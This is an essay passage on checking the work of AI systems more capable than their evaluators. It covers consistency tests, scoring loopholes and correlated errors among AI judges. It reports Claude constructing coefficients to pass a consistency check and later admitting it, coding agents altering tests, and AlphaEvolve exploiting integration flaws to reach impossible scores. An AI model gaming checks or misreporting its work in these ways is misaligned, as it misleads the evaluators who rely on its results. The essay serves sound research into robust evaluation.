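Claude did not know which checks would test its results, so Schwartz listed the standard ones. One was *renormalisation group invariance*, which requires that the final prediction not depend on the arbitrary energy scale introduced in the calculation. Another was the *fixed-order limit*, in which the new formula, expanded in powers of the strength of the force, must reproduce the terms physicists already know. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude carried out each one in about five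 minutes, while a student unfamiliar with it might have needed two weeks.

These checks worked partly because Claude had not already fitted its results to them. A system that knows about a check can do so. When Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas had the right fixed-order limit, it produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper, and later admitted that it had constructed some of them to satisfy a consistency condition. An evaluator who saw only that the condition held would have learned nothing about whether those coefficients were correct. Coding agents that alter their tests to fit their output create the same problem.

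#### Searching for loopholes

Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, search for high scores by design. AlphaEvolve has a language model rewrite programs, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems, mostly searches for an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36.

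The researchers also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring program. One problem asked for a function that keeps a certain integral large. Mathematicians had proved that the quantity in question could not exceed 0.411. When the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always eventually found a very irregular one that caused errors in the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

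For example, suppose a program integrates a function from 0 to 1 by averaging its values at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. At each of these points cos²(100πx) equals 1, so the program reports an integral of 1, although the true value is ½. A person choosing functions for other reasons would almost never pick this one, but a search that rewards large integrals will favor it.

Here the proven limit gave the game away. Without it, a slightly inflated score could have passed for a new record. Georgiev and colleagues describe several ways to close such loopholes:

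- For similar integral problems, they allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, which leave nothing hidden between the sample points. They say they would do the same if they returned to the problem above.
- To find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, they required the total overlap to be below about 10⁻²⁰. A mathematical argument then shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby. This raised the best known number from 592 to 593.
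- They calculated the area covered by overlapping triangles with a geometry library, then again by sampling points.
- For one family of point sets, another AI system derived a formula for the size of the set, which they compared with the actual size in several cases. In one instance a third system turned the proof into Lean.

The point sets also show the limits of these checks. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare with and the proof was too hard for the Lean system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that used AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics among the mathematician's remaining jobs, which an evaluator can't do without being able to tell whether a score reflects the intended question.

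#### Consistency on demand

Forecasts are easy to adjust in this way, because a few lines of arithmetic can make any set of probabilities consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) adjusted forecasts by a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news. Moving the probabilities to a consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse.

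A model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers did much better. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7%. Inconsistency is therefore more useful as a clue to where the reasoning went wrong than as an error to remove by adjusting the numbers.

Improving a model's results on one check may not improve its results on others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the check on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the check on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster until it did better on the checks they had chosen, but saw no reliable gain in accuracy or on other checks. They warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to score well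 on the measure without forecasting better.

Keeping some checks secret is a fragile safeguard on its own, because a system that knows physics well can guess many of the checks a physicist will use. Secrecy works better when the evaluator can draw new questions after the system has committed to its answers, as Freivalds's method does with random vectors. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, was almost perfectly coherent when they asked about all 14 events at once and less so when they asked about each in a separate session. An evaluator learns more from separate sessions because the model cannot fit its answers to one another.

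### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many evaluators now use one AI model to check another. As with independently written codes, the value of the check depends on how often the two fail together, which several studies have measured.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one set of about 14,000 questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set of about 12,000 questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company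 and design.

Even unrelated people would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, the overlap between models can be extreme. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), there were 160 questions out of about 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six others, 36 of them agreed on a wrong answer.

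Comparing two models' answers can catch many more errors with some pairs of models than with others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong, which is the share of errors that comparing them would miss. For four example pairs on a set of hard science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

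A checker that is weaker than the system it grades can also accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models by comparing their answers with the judge's own, and found that the judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. In a worst case, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 questions right, its judge gets 70 right, and the judge gives the same wrong answer as the system on all ten of the system's errors. The judge then accepts 80 answers, including all ten wrong ones, and rejects 20 correct ones.

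In Schwartz's work, GPT and Claude caught each other's mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Schwartz treated agreement among Claude, GPT and Gemini as a good sign, but still found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinite quantities from the calculation, which left a stray log(4π) that they could not resolve.

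Using a different kind of checker helps. The Berends–Giele recursion is a mechanical rule, and a simulation or an interval-arithmetic library does not pick up misconceptions from training text. But if the system being tested writes the code that connects the library to the problem, it may carry a misunderstanding of the question into the check. People can share a system's misconceptions too, as when the wrong factorisation formula also looked natural to Schwartz.

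### What a weaker evaluator can do

Finding an error can take much less ability than finding the answer. A beginner who would lose every game to Leela can see that it evaluates the same position differently when the board is rotated. Evaluators should therefore search for violations, as Fluri and colleagues did with a genetic algorithm, instead of sampling ordinary questions.

If no violation turns up, the evaluator has to estimate f. The practical way is to collect the system's wrong answers to questions that are hard for it but whose answers the evaluator already has, and count how many pass the checks. These should be real mistakes, because seeded faults that resemble a check make it look more effective than it is. Even then, the system may fail differently on the questions that matter. Simple checks also become less useful as systems improve, because the crude errors go first and a larger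 share of those that remain may be consistent ones. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 broke the rule on opposites about a fifth as often, but broke Bayes' rule nearly as often.

This is the strongest objection to relying on such checks for very capable systems, and it has only a partial answer. Better systems should also make fewer errors overall, so the chance that an answer is wrong may fall even while f, the share of wrong answers that pass, rises. If 2% of answers are wrong and f is one half, an answer that passes still has about a 1% chance of being wrong, but nearly all of the confidence in it comes from the system's track record, which covers only questions whose answers somebody could mark.

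An evaluator can often do better by asking a system that derives a formula to prove it. A system that finds an optimum may also be able to supply a certificate that it is optimal. Checking a proof or certificate requires no assumptions about the system's tendencies or goals, but the evaluator must still understand the statement being proved. In the gluon case, a proof turned the formula from a well-supported guess into an established result.

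No answer to the government's energy question can be proved. Its advisers can split the question up, check the arithmetic and the physics, test whether forecasts made in separate sessions are coherent with one another, and score the short-range forecasts once the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar measured the coherence of forecasts for stock returns two, five and ten years ahead without waiting for the results. But a set of fifty-year forecasts could pass all these checks and still be wrong, and the advisers would have no way to find out before the policy had run its course.
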